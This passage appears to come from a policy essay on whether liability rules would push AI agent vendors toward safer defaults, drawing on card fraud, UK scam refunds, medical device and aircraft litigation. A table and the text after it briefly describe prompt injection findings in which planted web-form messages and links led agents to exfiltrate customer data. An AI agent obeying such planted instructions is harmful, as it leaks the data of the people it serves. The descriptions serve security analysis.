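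The fall may not have lasted. The industry's count of payment scam losses rose 19% in 2025 to £576.4 million, according to Payment Expert (2026). Frontier Economics attributes the rise largely to timing, because the industry counts a claim when a firm closes it, and victims of investment scams can take 18 months to report them. That explanation is weaker for the first half of 2026, because fewer of the claims closed then can date from before the rule. Losses in that period were £316 million, up 22% on a year earlier, and cases rose 25%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). These figures include overseas payments and larger companies, so they don't show that scams covered by the rule have increased.

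The banks also argue that the rule targets the wrong companies. In the first half of 2026, 58% of cases began on online platforms, which owe victims nothing under the rule. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, wants enforceable duties on platforms and telecoms firms. The banks would gain from sharing the cost, but the point is fair. Making the merchant pay for a flaw in its vendor's agent has the same weakness.

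### Lawsuits over medical devices

Card networks and the British regulator wrote their rules in advance. Most proposals for agents rely at least partly on courts, and the evidence on lawsuits is more mixed.

In 1993 the economists Viscusi and Moore found that large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research relative to their size. The relationship reversed where liability costs were very high. This is a correlation from one decade, but it counts against the claim that liability generally stops companies from developing new products.

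Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. When a company faced mass lawsuits over a type of device, it became about 40% less likely to apply for approval of a new device of that type. The slowdown lasted through the litigation, about seven years on average, and ended soon afterwards. It did not spread to the companies' other products. Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones, with fewer reports of deaths and injuries.

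An agent vendor might accept that trade, but seven years is a very long time for a product that changes every few months. The paper also says a company has a reason to delay a safer design during a lawsuit, since in some states the plaintiff can use the redesign as evidence that the original was defective. A vendor facing claims over a leak might hesitate to switch on an approved-recipients list for the same reason.

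Liability did much more damage when it fell on the wrong company. Vitek, which made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients then sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had the money to pay. Suppliers became unwilling to sell materials to any implant maker, because the sales brought in little revenue for the legal risk involved.

In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) found that patents for implants fell 36% compared with those for other medical devices, even after excluding jaw and breast implants, the two types at the centre of the lawsuits. American firms were affected more than foreign ones, which could buy from other suppliers. DuPont's own polymer research continued as before. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing the implants, and patenting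 recovered four to five years later.

The model provider is in much the same position as DuPont. It sells a general-purpose input to many industries, often to small companies that could not pay a large claim. If customers could sue it for every leak by any agent built on its model, it might refuse to supply the riskiest uses. Since so many deployments depend on three providers, one provider's withdrawal could affect a large part of the market. A sensible rule would therefore make providers liable for failures of the model and make whoever chose the agent's tools and permissions liable for those choices.

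### Small aircraft

By the 1980s American makers of small aircraft were facing lawsuits over planes they had built decades earlier. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) report that the industry's liability costs rose 775% between 1976 and 1986, and they attribute a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to those costs. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986. Recession and fuel prices also hurt sales in those years, so liability may not explain the whole fall.

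In this case, liability reduced safety. Owners kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led more people to buy home-built aircraft, which crash more often.

In 1994 Congress ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they reached 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that age limit to study how owners and pilots responded. Manufacturers could do nothing about aircraft they had sold 18 years earlier, so any change in accidents had to come mostly from the people who owned and flew them. In a 2013 Marginal Revolution post on the finished study, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, Tabarrok says the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%. For example, pilots made fewer night flights and owners retired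 some old planes.

Defenders of the present rules could reasonably cite this study as evidence that a merchant protected by its vendor's liability would take less care with its own choices, such as whether to keep old licence numbers. But the study offers little evidence about vendors that run agents on their own servers. Those vendors keep control of the agent and can change the default for every customer in one update, which no aircraft maker could do for planes it sold in 1970. The comparison with aircraft fits better when a vendor sells software that customers install and then never update.

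The British refund rule has so far shown no similar effect. The Payment Systems Regulator found no evidence that customers were acting recklessly, and firms rejected only about 3% of claims, by value, for customer carelessness. But only 24% of people knew the rule existed, so most could not have been relying on it. A business that buys an agent is more likely to have read its contract and to know what protection it has.

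### Safer defaults without a judgment

Some software companies have changed their defaults although no court had found them liable. In 2024 criminals used passwords collected by malware to steal data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for businesses. Snowflake offered multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a phone code, but left individual users to switch it on, and the accounts the thieves entered didn't have it. Snowflake and investigators warned roughly 165 organisations that they might be affected.

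Snowflake's customers were the first to pay over the theft. AT&T, which lost call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers, agreed in 2025 to pay $28 million to settle claims. Snowflake was also sued, and in October 2024 a federal panel sent the lawsuits to a single court in Montana. That month, Snowflake made multi-factor login the default for password users in new accounts, and in December it announced a plan to phase out password-only logins.

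This case supports both sides. Snowflake acted within months, long before any trial, so a vendor can act before its liability is settled. But it already faced lawsuits, angry customers and bad publicity, and nobody can separate their effects. It also acted only after the thefts, although the safeguard was old and cheap.

Microsoft took much longer with macros, small programs that people embed in Office documents. Criminals had been spreading malware through macros since the 1990s, and Microsoft had left users to decide whether to run each document's macros. In February 2022 it announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. It paused the change in July after users complained and resumed it within weeks.

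The change appears to have worked quickly on the attacks it addressed. The security company Proofpoint counted about 66% fewer attacks using macros in June 2022 than in October 2021, as criminals anticipated the block. Over the same months, attacks using container files and shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. The default still seems worthwhile, because it closed an easy route and left criminals with ones that took more clicks from the victim. But users were exposed to the unsafe default for more than two decades while Microsoft paid almost nothing for it, and that delay is the better argument for liability.

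### What agent vendors have changed

Agent vendors have tightened some defaults since 2025, mostly after researchers embarrassed them.

| Company | Change | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, September 2025 | Agents can send output only to web addresses on a trusted list | Noma Security showed that a planted message in a web form could extract customer records |
| Microsoft, autumn 2025 | New features that let agents act on a Windows computer are off until an administrator turns them on | Its own warning about prompt injection |
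| Microsoft, autumn 2025 | Copilot's diagrams no longer contain working links | A researcher used a link to carry data out |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Its browser agent launched to a small group, with financial sites blocked and approval required for risky actions | Its own tests, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | An optional "Lockdown Mode" restricts ChatGPT's contact with outside systems | The risk of data theft by prompt injection |

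The companies publicly described these changes as security measures and did not mention lawsuits. This is weak evidence about their motives, because a company has good legal reasons not to write that it fears being sued, and its lawyers may have read the same research as its engineers.

OpenAI's mode is the least like a safer default, because customers have to find it and choose it. The company presented it as unnecessary for most users, and a wine merchant would probably never see it.

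Salesforce's change is the closest to what reformers want, but it left some ways to get data out. Before the change, Noma's researchers had extracted data through an expired web address that Salesforce still trusted, which they bought for $5. A year later, Zenity's attack still got records out. A rule that made Salesforce liable only for lacking a list of trusted addresses would not have covered the second attack.

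Vendors have been quicker to fix demonstrated leak routes than to remove abilities that customers like. This is roughly what one would expect from companies that face bad publicity but not legal claims. A named, demonstrable flaw attracts publicity, whereas people see an agent's ability to email anyone as a feature until it leads to a leak.

### Whether the same conditions hold for agents

Liability for card payments and transfers seems to have worked best when somebody could check whether the safeguard was there, the loss was easy to trace, and the liable party could pay.

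| Condition | Card fraud | UK payment scams | Leaks by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable safeguard | A shop has a chip terminal or it doesn't | The rule names none and leaves the choice to firms | Easy to check for settings, hard for a model's resistance to attack |
| Traceable loss | The amount is on the cardholder's statement | Bank records show the amount and both accounts | Often unnoticed, and hard to value |
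| Solvent payer | Banks and shops, through the networks' refund system | Supervised payment firms | From Microsoft to a five-person start-up |

The chip-card liability rule would transfer fairly well to AI agents. A vendor that shipped an agent with no limit on recipients would pay for a leak by email, and a merchant that switched the limit off would pay instead. A court or arbitrator could settle most cases by checking the settings. The rule would have the same weakness that damaged chips exposed in cards, because a vendor could comply and still leave another way for data to leak. It would therefore need regular revision.

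The British approach avoids that problem by not requiring any specific safeguard. Banks reimburse customers who lose money to scams and decide for themselves how to prevent the losses. Applying this approach to agents would mean strict liability, which would face the same objections to making vendors insure against an attack they can't fully stop. Banks can't stop every scam either, but they can spread the cost over millions of customers.

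Data leaks by AI agents differ most from payment fraud in whether victims notice the loss. A cardholder can see a strange purchase on a statement, and someone who has sent £5,000 to a criminal usually finds out eventually, but someone whose order history has leaked may not find out.

The invented vendor from the previous section has a safer default that costs $3 million a year and prevents $6 million of losses. If people noticed and traced only 40% of those losses, and the vendor paid only for that share, the default would save it $2.4 million. That is less than the default costs, so the vendor would do better to ship the agent without it. Liability changes the vendor's decision only if it expects to pay for more than half the losses.

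A law could correct for this by setting damages above the provable loss, as California does with fixed sums for some data, or by requiring vendors to keep records of their agents' runs and presuming fault if they don't. Without such a measure, a liability rule that looks strict might have very little effect on vendors' defaults.

Card networks could take the money directly from a shop's payments, and the British regulator can act against a bank that doesn't refund, so neither system needs a lawsuit. AI agents have no equivalent network that every vendor and deployer has joined. Large model providers could write similar rules into their terms, but they have little reason to do so.

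Large vendors can pay damages, but small ones would need insurance, and insurers have begun to limit coverage for AI. Premiums may not yet reward care. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half the underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately. Yet only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. An insurer that overrates its clients' precautions will charge careful and careless vendors much the same.

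### Side effects

Vendors can respond to liability without making their products safer, and the cheapest way is to issue a warning. Under the British rule, a firm can refuse a refund if the customer ignored its warnings and showed too little caution. One firm rejected over a quarter of its claims on this ground, while others rejected none. A vendor liable for leaks might similarly tell deployers to review every message, knowing that few will, and cite that instruction after a leak. A rule that considered only what the default does, and not instructions in a manual, would remove most of the benefit of doing this.

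Withdrawing a feature can be a good response to liability. If a vendor stops its agent from emailing strangers, customers lose some convenience, but thieves can no longer use those emails to steal data. Withdrawal becomes a problem when vendors drop useful functions or refuse certain customers because they can't predict how a court will rule. The implant makers' suppliers left the market for that reason, and the sales they lost were trivial compared with what patients lost. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year.

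The evidence on small companies is thinner. The British evaluation found no clear sign that the refund rule had driven firms out of the market, but it covers only one year. Refund costs fell or rose by less than 0.5% of revenue at most firms, but rose by 2.6% of revenue at one. Smaller and growing firms found the costs harder to absorb and told the evaluators they also worried about rare, very large claims, even with the £85,000 cap. A leak has no such limit, since one planted message can expose all the customers of a vendor's clients.

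Legislators might accept a cap on damages for small vendors if driving those vendors out of business would leave personal data less protected. A merchant whose vendor closed wouldn't necessarily go back to answering its own email. Some merchants would build an agent from a toolkit, as some pilots turned to home-built planes, and few would think to limit whom the agent could write to.
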